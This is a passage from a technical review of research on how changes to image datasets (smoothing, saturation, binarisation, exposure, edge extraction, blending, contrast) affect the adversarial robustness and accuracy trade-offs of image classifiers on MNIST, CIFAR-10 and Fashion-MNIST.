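| 7.12 | 91.3% (3) | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% (4) | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% (5) | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At the same distance, robust accuracy differs by seven to nine points between smoothed and binarised digits. So this distance does not determine robustness.

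The reason may be that on smoothed digits, more of the distance comes from differences that the attacker can erase, even though the total distance is the same. For binarised digits, a distance of 7.12 requires α = 0.821, which puts the background at 0.09 and the ink at 0.91. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can bring these to 0.39 and 0.61, but thresholding at 0.5 still separates them. Smoothed digits have grey halos, and at size 3 the same attacker can move a halo pixel with a value of 1/3 anywhere from 0.03 to 0.63.

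The comparison covers only MNIST and a narrow range of distances. It shows that an average ℓ2 distance leaves a good deal unexplained, but not that distance is irrelevant.

### Model size

The distance between classes could also affect how large a network must be to classify robustly. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that lie on two spheres, one inside the other. The usual kind of network separates classes with a boundary made of flat pieces. If that boundary is a symmetric convex solid that fits between the spheres, it needs at least e^(n/(2r²)) faces, where n is the number of dimensions and r is the outer radius divided by the inner radius. An attacker who can move points on both spheres effectively brings the spheres closer together, which lowers r. In 100 dimensions, lowering r from 2 to 1.5 raises the minimum from about 270,000 faces to about 4.5 billion. A network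 large enough to classify clean images could therefore be too small to classify them robustly, though real decision boundaries need not be convex.

The MNIST experiments partly support this. Ding and colleagues varied the number of filters in LeNet5 from an eighth of the default to four times the default. With an eighth, robust accuracy was 94.5% on binarised digits but only 59.3% on digits smoothed at size 6. At the default width it was 98.1% and 87.6%, so widening the network helped far more on the smoothed digits. At four times the default it was 98.0% and 87.2%, still a gap of almost 11 points.

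On CIFAR-10, the experimenters tried three widths of the same 28-layer network, with a default width of 4. The gap in the table is the robust generalisation gap.

| Saturation level p | Width | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (original) | 0.25 | 57.1% | 32.4% | 35.0% | −2.6 |
| 2 (original) | 1 | 78.4% | 50.4% | 45.5% | 4.9 |
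| 2 (original) | 4 | 85.4% | 90.3% | 43.2% | 47.1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 76.4% | 95.5% | 75.5% | 20.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 79.9% | 99.9% | 79.4% | 20.5 |

On the original photographs, the widest network resists attacks on 90.3% of the images it trained on but only 43.2% of new ones, so its main problem can hardly be that it is too small. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images reduced to a limited set of colours, where adversarial training reached nearly 100% robustness on training images and no more than 50% on test images.

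Saturation helps networks of different widths in different ways. At width 4, robust accuracy on the training images was already high, and most of the 36-point rise on test images comes from a smaller generalisation gap. At width 1 the gap grows, but test accuracy still rises by 30 points because the network can now fit the attacked training images. Saturation therefore seems to make robust classification easier both to fit and to generalise.

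Nearly all of the 20.5-point gap that remains at p = 16 is present without any attack. The widest network correctly labels 99.9% of the clean training photographs and 79.9% of the clean test photographs, a difference of 20.0 points.

On attacked versions of the original test photographs, the width-1 network was slightly more accurate than the width-4 network (45.5% against 43.2%), despite its much lower accuracy on clean images. Similarly, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that with the strength of robust regularisation held fixed, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but their predictions were less stable under attack. The researchers recommend increasing the regularisation along with the width.

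Ding and colleagues conclude that robust test accuracy levels off after width 1, but they did not test wide enough networks to show this. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained the same type of 28-layer network at widths up to 20. At the end of training, robust error first fell with width, then rose, then fell again from a width of about 5. The widest network that Ding and colleagues tried was just short of this second fall. Robust accuracy on test images was 48.6% at width 10 and 51.2% at width 20.

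### Training-set size

For the last test, Ding and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training sets. They published these results only as graphs. With few images, adversarially trained networks fitted the training set well but failed on new images under attack, and the gap between training and test performance shrank as the set grew. On MNIST, robust accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images, so more digits would probably not improve it on the smoothed versions. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising at the full training set.

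So a shortage of data could still explain the CIFAR-10 results. The two binarised datasets also need different amounts of data, although every pixel in both is 0 or 1, so binarising evidently doesn't make all image collections equally easy to learn from.

The subset experiments used ten times the usual weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training to limit overfitting. They can show trends as the number of images changes, but their accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the main experiment.

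### Would stronger attacks change the results?

The reliance on PGD matters most for heavily saturated photographs, where the attack lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point at p = 16. The network may be robust, or its gradients may fail to guide PGD to adversarial examples, as with the CIFAR-10 model whose score AutoAttack cut from 79.67% to 40.22%.

For these versions, though, the saturation formula guarantees that a robust classifier exists. CIFAR-10 stores colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so none lies exactly at the midpoint. The two nearest, 127 and 128, become 0.25 and 0.75 at p = 16, and an attacker who can move them by at most 0.031 cannot push either across 0.5. A classifier that first rounds every value to 0 or 1 would therefore undo any attack within the budget. If it then applied the standard network that scored 80.3% on binarised photographs, its robust accuracy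 would be 80.3% against any such attack. The same argument works for p = 8 and above. Even if AutoAttack showed that the adversarially trained networks are weaker than they appear, that would not mean these versions of CIFAR-10 are hard to defend.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested CIFAR-10 networks with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was usually three to five points higher under PGD. Lowering the result for the original photographs by that much would widen the gap between them and the saturated ones. The results at p = 3 and p = 4 are less certain, because the rounding argument does not fully cover them and PGD's error there could be different.

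The gradient-free Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, lowering accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than their improved versions of PGD. An error of that size would probably not erase the 12-point fall between original and heavily smoothed digits, but it might change the order of neighbouring smoothing sizes, which are often only one or two points apart.

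No one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment with AutoAttack, although later work, including *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), treats the finding as established. The closest work to a replication, *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020), applied full binarisation to only two CIFAR-10 classes. It found that all four models tested, including a support vector machine and a neural network, were more robust on the binarised images, with slightly lower clean accuracy. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) used Square Attack on CIFAR-10 networks with a reduced set of colours, and the attack never did better than gradient attacks adapted to the defence. But the network in that study reduces the colours after the attacker has altered the image, so the result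 shows only that a well-designed gradient attack can succeed despite coarse colours.

### Training settings and single runs

The lack of early stopping is a more serious weakness than the choice of attack. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Rice and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network of width 10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but finished at 48.6%. Ding and colleagues used almost the same schedule, cutting the rate after about 102 and 154 passes through the data and ending at 205. They report no early stopping, so their 43.2% on the original photographs is probably well below the network's peak.

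If stopping early had added the same 8.2 points on the original photographs and nothing at p = 16, the rise from saturation would still be 28 points, down from 36. The network of width 1 overfits little, with a generalisation gap of only 4.9 points on the original photographs, yet saturation still raises its robust accuracy by 30 points. The slight advantage of width 1 over width 4 is much more doubtful, because Rice and colleagues found that the best robust accuracy during training kept improving with width.

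Weight decay also affects robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0002, the value in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, to 0.0005, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 52.1% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Ding and colleagues used the same settings for every version, and those settings may suit some versions better than others, so small differences in robust accuracy are less trustworthy. The figures for lost clean accuracy depend less on training settings. Early stopping, for example, changed clean accuracy by only half a percentage point in the network that Rice and colleagues studied.

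The experiment used one family of networks for each dataset, so it cannot show how much the results depend on architecture. The dependence seems modest on ordinary CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues trained six architectures with the same settings and got robust accuracies between 53.6% and 56.6% under PGD attack.

Ding and colleagues also do not report how much results vary between training runs, and some of their figures suggest that the variation can be large for small networks. LeNet5 with an eighth of the usual filters reached 71.7% robust accuracy on digits smoothed at size 8 but only 59.3% at size 6, the reverse of the usual order. The results are far more regular at the default width. Robust accuracy falls at every step from binarised digits to the heaviest smoothing, and on CIFAR-10 it rises at each of the nine steps from p = 1 to p = 16. Random variation of several percentage points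 would almost certainly have broken that order somewhere.

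## Why a fixed budget means something different after the pixels change

Ding and colleagues kept the attacker's budget fixed when they changed the pixel values, but the effect of a budget depends on those values. A change of 0.3 does little harm if the classifier only has to tell black from white, but it can erase the difference between two greys. The calculations below for rounding, smoothing and saturation are not in their paper but follow from its formulas.

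### Rounding on binary images

Suppose every pixel in a dataset is exactly 0 or 1 and the budget ε is below 1/2. Take any classifier h for these images and build a new classifier g, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before applying h:

g(z) = h( round(z) )

Because ε is below 1/2, an attacker cannot push any pixel across the threshold. So round(x + δ) = x for every permitted change δ, and g(x + δ) = h(x). This makes the robust accuracy of g equal to the clean accuracy of h. No classifier can be more accurate under attack than on clean images, since an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The best possible robust accuracy on binary images therefore equals the best possible clean accuracy, and the data do not force a trade-off.

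The proof also covers images with more than two pixel levels, as long as neighbouring levels are more than 2ε apart. Only two levels fit between 0 and 1 at ε = 0.3, but 16 fit at ε = 8/255, spaced 17/255 apart.

### Certified results and learned filters

Ding and colleagues based their claim that binarised digits are easy to defend on certified accuracy, not on the rounding argument. Certified accuracy was 97.0% on the binarised digits and 62.3% on the originals. Both figures come from Wong and Kolter's method, which computes an outer bound on everything the network could output for images within the budget and uses training to push that bound towards the correct label.

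Most of that difference came from the method, not the digits. Newer methods rely on interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of every unit from layer to layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tuned such methods carefully and certified 93.95% of the original test digits at 0.3. The same network classified 94.66% correctly under their attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, certified 94.00%, with 98.52% clean accuracy. They got nearly the same results from three different training methods and suspect that this family of methods has reached its limit on MNIST.

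Certified accuracy on the original digits is therefore about 94%, not 62.3%. The 97.0% for binarised digits is also out of date. The double-width LeNet5 that Ding and colleagues trained in the standard way labelled 99.4% of binarised test digits correctly, and if a rounding step were added before it, it would keep that accuracy against any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5. Certified accuracy is still higher on binarised digits, but by about five points instead of 35.

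The thresholding filters that adversarial training produced in the robust MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues provided part of the same defence. Each had a single non-zero weight and therefore computed

ReLU(αx − β)

which is αx − β when that is positive and zero otherwise. A pixel whose value stays below β/α produces zero whatever the attacker does to it. If β/α is above 0.3, this shuts the attacker out of every black pixel. White pixels remain exposed, because the filter's output still varies as a pixel drops from 1 to 0.7, but they are a small minority. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) puts about 82% of MNIST pixels near 0 and 8% near 1. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern in two networks that started from different random weights, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

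### Digits with grey edges

About 10% of MNIST pixels are intermediate greys, and these weaken the rounding defence on the original digits. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding threshold. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested an ordinary network with a rounding step in front, trained and evaluated on the original digits. Clean accuracy was 98.5%, but a large collection of attacks at ε = 0.3 reduced it to 64%. The same design would lose no accuracy to these attacks on fully binarised digits, so the grey pixels account for the whole loss.

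Smoothing gives the attacker many more grey pixels to work with. A white pixel can fall to 0.7, and a blurred dark pixel of value v can rise to v + 0.3. A threshold can separate the two only if v is below 0.4. The table gives v for a dark pixel in three positions, assuming that the white areas around it are wide compared with the filter:

| Filter size | Beside a straight edge | In an inner corner | In a one-pixel gap between two white areas |
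| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/3 (0.33) | 5/9 (0.56) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| 5 | 2/5 (0.40) | 16/25 (0.64) | 4/5 (0.80) |
| 7 | 3/7 (0.43) | 33/49 (0.67) | 6/7 (0.86) |

The threshold works along straight edges at size 3, since 0.33 can rise only to 0.63. At size 5 the two ranges meet at 0.7, and at size 7 they overlap. The threshold already fails at size 3 in corners and narrow gaps, which can matter a good deal for recognising digits because a small gap may be all that separates a 3 from an 8.

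The arithmetic fits the direction of the results but not their details. Robust accuracy falls gradually as the filter grows, with no sudden change around size 5. Real pen strokes are also narrow. Beside a stroke two pixels wide, a filter of size 7 gives v = 2/7, which is fainter than the halo at size 3. By this arithmetic, thin strokes should become easier to separate from their surroundings as the filter grows.

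Other defences might still work where a threshold fails. A classifier can also look at a pixel's neighbours, and a stray bright pixel without a halo would look suspicious. To make two smoothed digits impossible to tell apart, an attacker must be able to turn both into the same image, which requires every pixel of one to be within 0.6 of the matching pixel of the other. Smoothing leaves ink at 1 and distant background at 0, so two digits of different classes will usually differ by more than 0.6 at some pixel. A much better classifier than the one with 83.1% at size 8 may therefore exist, even though adversarial training did not find it.

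### Why rounding fails on ordinary photographs

Photographs have no natural threshold for rounding pixel values. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by counting the rounded images an attacker could produce from each picture. On MNIST, with two levels, the attacker could change the rounded value of only 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image, giving 2⁴⁷ possible images. On CIFAR-10, with a palette of 300 colours, the median was about 300²⁷⁶, a number with 684 digits.

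A larger palette allows more outcomes, so the comparison favours MNIST. But a smaller palette can make a classifier less accurate, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with a single-pixel image. In their example, the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. Rounding to a few widely spaced values merges intervals from both classes, while rounding to many closely spaced values lets an attacker move the pixel from one value to the next. This dilemma hardly arises on MNIST, because its pixel values already fall into two widely separated groups.

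Their experimental results support this. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 87.25% clean and 45.50% robust accuracy without rounding. Rounding each colour to 16 levels and retraining raised these to 87.65% and 47.18%, while using two levels lowered them to 78.35% and 38.32%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, adding a rounding step in front of an adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32%.

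The MNIST figure may be too high. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth approximation to compute one. Under this attack, a standard network retrained with rounding kept 80.91% accuracy. Schott and colleagues used a broader set of attacks on a similar design and got 64%. Chen and colleagues also tried to prove robustness by listing every rounded image within the attacker's reach and checking the network's label for each. This certified 96.43% of test digits at a budget of 0.1 but only 4.31% at 0.3, where 95.67% of the digits had more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) rounded versions, too many to check with reasonable computing time.

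In the two-level result, Chen and colleagues' network was much less robust than the one Ding and colleagues trained on binarised CIFAR-10. Both groups used adversarial training on photographs reduced to the same eight colours, with the same budget. Clean accuracy was similar, at 78.35% for Chen and colleagues and 80.0% for Ding and colleagues, but robust accuracy was 38.32% and 79.7% respectively. The networks and the lengths of the attacks also differed, but these can hardly explain a gap of 41 points. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues let the attacker change the photograph before the rounding, when many colour values were still close to the threshold.

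With 16 levels the order matters even more. A standard network that Chen and colleagues retrained on 16-level photographs labelled 94.22% of them correctly. An attacker who altered the photographs before the rounding, with a budget of only 2/255, cut this to 13.84%. If the dataset itself consisted of 16-level photographs and the attacker altered them afterwards, rounding again would undo every change of up to 8/255, because the levels lie 17/255 apart. The same network would then keep its 94.22% against any attack within that budget. Reducing a photograph to 16 levels also moves no colour value by more than 8/255, so an alteration no larger than the attacker's budget could raise the achievable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94%, far above anything in the saturation experiment and with hardly any loss of clean accuracy.

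### Saturation as a budget that varies by pixel

Saturation at a finite level p works less abruptly, but it too changes what the attacker can do. Write S for the saturation formula, which preserves the order of colour values, and S⁻¹ for its inverse. An attacker on the saturated photograph may move S(x) to anything between S(x) − ε and S(x) + ε. On the original photograph, this is the same as moving x to anything between

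S⁻¹( S(x) − ε ) and S⁻¹( S(x) + ε )

with both ends kept within the range from 0 to 1. Any classifier f for saturated photographs also has a twin for the originals, which saturates the picture and then applies f. The twin gives the same answers under the translated attack as f does under the ordinary one. Attacking saturated photographs with a fixed budget is therefore equivalent to attacking the originals with a budget that depends on each pixel's value. For small ε it is roughly

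ε · (p/2) · |2x − 1|^(1 − 2/p)

The table shows the exact size of the largest change towards mid-grey permitted at ε = 8/255, in steps of 1/255 on the original scale. The figures for dark values are the same as for the corresponding light ones, and at mid-grey the figure applies in both directions. The last row shows how many of the 256 levels in an image file an attacker can move past mid-grey.

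| Original value | p = 1 | p = 2 (original) | p = 4 | p = 8 | p = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 31.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 0.75 | 8.6 | 8 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 27.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 8 | 13.8 | 24.5 | 42.2 |
| 1 (full brightness) | 4.1 | 8 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 51.6 |
| Levels that can cross the middle | 64 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Saturation makes light and dark values easier to change, and at p = 16 an attacker can darken a fully bright value by more than six times the original budget. Only values near the middle become harder to change. Robust accuracy nevertheless rises to 79.4%, which fits the idea that the network relies mainly on whether each colour value lies above or below the middle. Robust accuracy also falls as the count in the last row rises. At p = 1, four times as many levels can cross the middle as on the original photographs, and robust accuracy is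 ten points lower.

At p = 4, the network's robust accuracy is 64.0%, more than 16 points below its clean accuracy, and this gap remains unexplained. Only the levels 127 and 128 can cross the middle, and only by less than a ten-thousandth of the full range. If a photograph's colour values were evenly spread, about 24 of its 3,072 values would be at those two levels. Flipping them might account for part of the gap, but the network probably also relies on shading that the attacker can still change. The translation between budgets shows which classifiers are possible, but not which one a network will learn from 50,000 photographs.

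It also does not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 9.6 points on the original CIFAR-10. An attacker can move pixel values at 16 levels across the midpoint in those images, but that does not mean the attacker can make a cat indistinguishable from a dog.

### Equal clean error, very different robust error

Ding and colleagues constructed an example to show how far robustness can change while clean error stays at zero. Each image has d pixel values, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Its label is 1 if the first pixel is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other pixels. The Bayes classifier never errs on clean images, and its robust error is 2ε, the same as if the image had only one pixel. For CIFAR-10's dimensions and budget (d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255), that is 6.3%.

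Now suppose an invertible map sends every image with label 1 to an image whose pixel values sum to more than d/2, and every other image to one whose values sum to d/2 or less. The Bayes classifier for the new images checks whether the sum exceeds d/2, and it still never errs. But an attacker can now shift the sum by dε by moving every pixel by ε in the same direction. The attack fails only if the original sum was at least dε away from d/2.

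Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this happens. The probability that a sum lies at least dε from its mean is at most its variance divided by (dε)². A value confined to the range from 0 to 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most d/4. This gives

robust error ≥ 1 − (d/4)/(dε)² = 1 − 1/(4dε²)

With the same d and ε as before, the robust error is at least 91.7%. The true figure is higher, because this bound uses a variance of 1/4, while uniformly distributed values have a variance of 1/12. The standard deviation of the sum is then 16, and the attacker can shift the sum by about 96, so hardly any image lies far enough from the boundary to be safe.

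The example proves that an unchanged clean error guarantees nothing about robustness. It is weaker evidence about smoothing or saturation, because its map does not have to keep a picture recognisable. Ding and colleagues state that such a map is easy to construct but do not give one. For the bound to hold, the map must also leave the images evenly spread over the whole range of possible pixel values.

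Rounding does not help here because the images are spread evenly through the whole space, so a classifier that never errs has no freedom in where it draws the boundary. Binary images occupy only the corners of the space, so a classifier can label the points in between in any way without losing clean accuracy. Rounding labels those points in the safest way. A standard network can be just as accurate on the corners but label the points between them so badly that tiny changes fool it.

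### Different data or a different attacker?

One objection is that Ding and colleagues varied the attacker and not the difficulty of the data. At any finite saturation level, they could have kept the original photographs and used the budgets in the table above instead, but nobody would choose those budgets for real photographs. At p = 4, the attacker may change a mid-grey value by half a step, which is less than an 8-bit image file can record, and a fully bright one by 15 steps. Changing the budget on unaltered photographs affects robust accuracy about as much as saturation does. When Mao and colleagues adversarially trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 for two budgets, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.41% at 2/255 and 35.93% at 8/255, a difference of 36 points.

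The objection is correct for the saturated photographs, but it applies less exactly to the digits because smoothing mixes neighbouring pixels. An attacker can alter each pixel of a halo separately and produce a picture that is not the smoothed version of any digit, so no set of separate budgets for the original pixels would reproduce the attack. Still, smoothing helps the attacker mainly by creating grey pixels that the budget is large enough to turn white.

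Benchmarks use fixed budgets. Like most of the field, Mao and colleagues test MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. Their best certified accuracy is about 94% on MNIST at 0.3 and 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each score depends on both the dataset and the budget, so the difference does not by itself show how much harder photographs are to defend than digits. If reducing the photographs to 16 levels can change the achievable score so much, the score must depend on more than how hard it is to tell cats from dogs. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion well, but gives much less support to the idea that some image collections are inherently robust and others are not. Ding and colleagues ask how benchmark settings could match the robustness that real uses require, but leave the question to later research.

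The choice of budget can decide which of two defences looks better on the same dataset. Schott and colleagues compared the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with their own classifier, which rounds the image and then picks the digit class most likely to have generated it. At a budget of 0.3, the older network had 88% robust accuracy and the new classifier had 77%. But a change of 0.34 was enough to fool the older network on half the images, while the new classifier required 0.44, so at a budget of 0.35 the new classifier would have been ahead.

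The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is sometimes large enough to change which digit people see. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered test digits within this budget, making each one more like the most similar training digit of another class. In a study with 40 people, 21% of these changes altered the digit that people saw. When that happened, networks trained for robustness agreed with the new human label less than 5% of the time. The paper also shows two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after thresholding at 0.5, so a rounding classifier can't tell them apart. Robust accuracy counts the old label as correct in such cases, so a classifier can score well by ignoring changes that people would notice.

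## Other experiments that alter the dataset

Ding and colleagues chose smoothing and saturation to make MNIST and CIFAR-10 more alike, so their results don't show whether robustness is as sensitive to other changes. Researchers have also altered the exposure, contrast and size of images, changed which labels a network has to learn, and rebuilt training sets from a network's internal features. Robustness changed almost every time. But several of these studies used only standard training, so they measure how easily attacks fool ordinary networks, not how much a defence reduces clean accuracy.

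### Exposure

The mildest manipulation is gamma correction, which photographers use to adjust the exposure of a picture. It raises each pixel value to a power γ:

x̃ = x^γ

Raising each pixel value to a power γ brightens the picture when γ is below 1 and darkens it when γ is above 1. Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with γ between 0.6 and 1.4. At the brightest setting a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.66, and at the darkest it becomes 0.38. They trained and attacked new networks on each version, as in the saturation experiment. With standard training, clean accuracy was almost the same at every exposure. With adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy varied a good deal, though the paper shows the results only as a graph.

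Gamma correction has an inverse, so the attacker's budget can be converted into changes to the original photographs, as with saturation. At γ = 1.4, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of roughly 14 steps of 1/255 to an original value of 0.1, and about 6 steps to a value of 0.9. At γ = 0.6, the figures are about 5 and 13. The same budget therefore allows larger changes to the original's shadows when the photograph is darkened, and to its highlights when it is brightened.

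This result is harder to dismiss as artificial than the one for saturation. Ordinary photographs aren't limited to eight colours, as fully saturated images are, but two cameras can easily differ in exposure. Ding and colleagues warn that robust accuracy measured on one collection of photographs may overstate or understate robust accuracy on another collection showing the same things.

### Clothes and their outlines

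Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its ten classes are items of clothing, shown in shades of grey. Ding and colleagues made a second version with the Canny edge detector, a program that draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply and leaves the rest blank. They trained and attacked networks on both versions as they had on MNIST:

| Fashion-MNIST version | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | Accuracy cost | Clean-robust gap |
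| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| Edge drawings | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The edge drawings are harder to classify because they leave out shading and texture. Standard training gives an error rate of 11.7% on the drawings and 7.3% on the photographs. But the drawings are much easier to defend against attack, with robust accuracy 21 points higher than on the photographs.

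Clean accuracy depends on how much information images contain about their class, while robust accuracy also depends on whether an attacker can erase that information. Every pixel in an edge drawing is 0 or 1, so the standard network with a rounding step in front would keep its 88.3% accuracy if an attacker changed each pixel by less than 0.5. If the same edges were redrawn in two similar greys, 0.4 and 0.6, the drawings would contain the same information and the best possible clean accuracy would stay the same. But an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 could turn every drawing into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10%.

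On the photographs, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas removing everything except the edges lowers a standard network's accuracy by only 4.4 points. The edges are a less reliable guide for the adversarially trained network, which scores 81.2%, because the attacker changes the photograph itself, and a change of 0.3 can remove a faint edge or create a false one.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a new benchmark for robustness should be "harder in the right way". The clothing photographs and the edge drawings are both harder to classify than MNIST, but the photographs behave like CIFAR-10 and the drawings like binarised MNIST.

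### Digits and objects in the same images

These experiments changed the pixels but kept the task the same. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, also changed the task while keeping the images the same. They averaged each MNIST digit, pixel by pixel, with a CIFAR-10 photograph, then trained some networks to classify the digit in the blended image and others to classify the object. Both groups of networks were given the same kind of image and tested with the same attack, so a difference in robustness had to come from the task.

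They used three architectures: LeNet, the 50-layer ResNet50, and a network with a single fully connected hidden layer of 7,500 units. They trained each one 20 times per task, with matching initial weights across tasks, and enlarged the MNIST digits to the size and three colour channels of CIFAR-10. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, with budgets from 0 to 0.3. If f(ε) is a network's accuracy at budget ε, its robustness score is

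R = 1 / (0.3 · f(0)) · ∫ f(ε) dε, taken from ε = 0 to 0.3

A score of 1 means that accuracy never falls below its clean level. Dividing by f(0) stops a network from scoring well merely because its clean accuracy is high. The average scores at the end of training were:

| Images and task | ResNet50 | Fully connected network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, digits | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, digits | 0.30 | 0.15 |
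| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blended, objects | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Robustness is much higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 even when both face the same perturbation budgets, which the usual benchmarks do not ensure. LeNet shows the same gap, with 0.52 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10. On the blended images, classifying digits is more robust than classifying objects, so robustness depends on the labels as well as the pixels. This is probably because a digit consists of a few bold strokes, while an object's class depends partly on fainter shading. If so, robustness again depends on the size of the budget relative to the differences that distinguish the classes.

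Blended digits score lower than plain ones, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to the images being more complex. But averaging a digit with a photograph also halves the digit's contrast. Ignoring variation in the photograph, ink and background differ by 0.5 instead of 1, and an attacker can erase that difference by changing each by 0.25. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the added complexity from that of the lost contrast.

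None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the scores do not measure a trade-off. The low scores are also hard to distinguish, because a network with 80% clean accuracy would still score about 0.125 if it fell to random guessing after the smallest change. All the CIFAR-10 and object networks in the table therefore fail after a very small change.

### Contrast and size

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, halved and doubled the contrast of images from five datasets and retrained a network for each setting. They also used no adversarial training, but they tested two defences that compress an image before classifying it. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed between 97.97% and 98.44%. With no defence and an attack budget of 2/255, the network for half-contrast digits was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. With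 a one-step attack at 16/255, the gap grew to 33 points.

The direction of this effect is expected, because halving every difference between pixel values while keeping the budget fixed gives the attacker about the same power as doubling the budget on the original images. Raising the contrast should help for the same reason, and it usually did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). In several cases with a budget of 16/255, however, doubling the contrast gave worse results than leaving it unchanged. Pan and Zufelt suspect that too much contrast destroys details that a network needs.

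Pan and Zufelt also shrank and enlarged the images. Without a defence, networks trained on digits of 14 by 14 pixels were more robust than those trained on larger digits, with one exception, while CIFAR-100 networks did best at the original 32 by 32. The resized CIFAR-10 images are poor evidence because no network trained on them from scratch exceeded 65% accuracy, and the researchers had to start from weights learned at the original size.

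Pan and Zufelt attribute the weakness on enlarged digits partly to the greater number of pixels an attacker can change. However, a classifier can offset this advantage by averaging pixels. Suppose each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels. A classifier can average every block to recover the small image, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε cannot change any average by more than ε. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore the same at both sizes. Pan and Zufelt's enlargement blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying them, so the argument holds only approximately for their images. Still, the argument suggests that the weakness comes from what classifiers learn in standard training rather than from the digits themselves.

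### Training sets built from a network's features

All these experiments attack the altered images, so a change in what an attack can erase within its perturbation budget might explain each result. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by altering only the training images and testing every network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

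By a feature they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but a small perturbation can make it predict the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard classifiers rely heavily on such features because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the training loss.

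To build a training set with mostly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. They then took another training photograph at random, perhaps of a lorry, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the dog. They added the result to the new set with the label "dog". Features that the adversarially trained network ignored kept roughly their values from the lorry photograph, so on average they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers built another set in the same way from a standard network.

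| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

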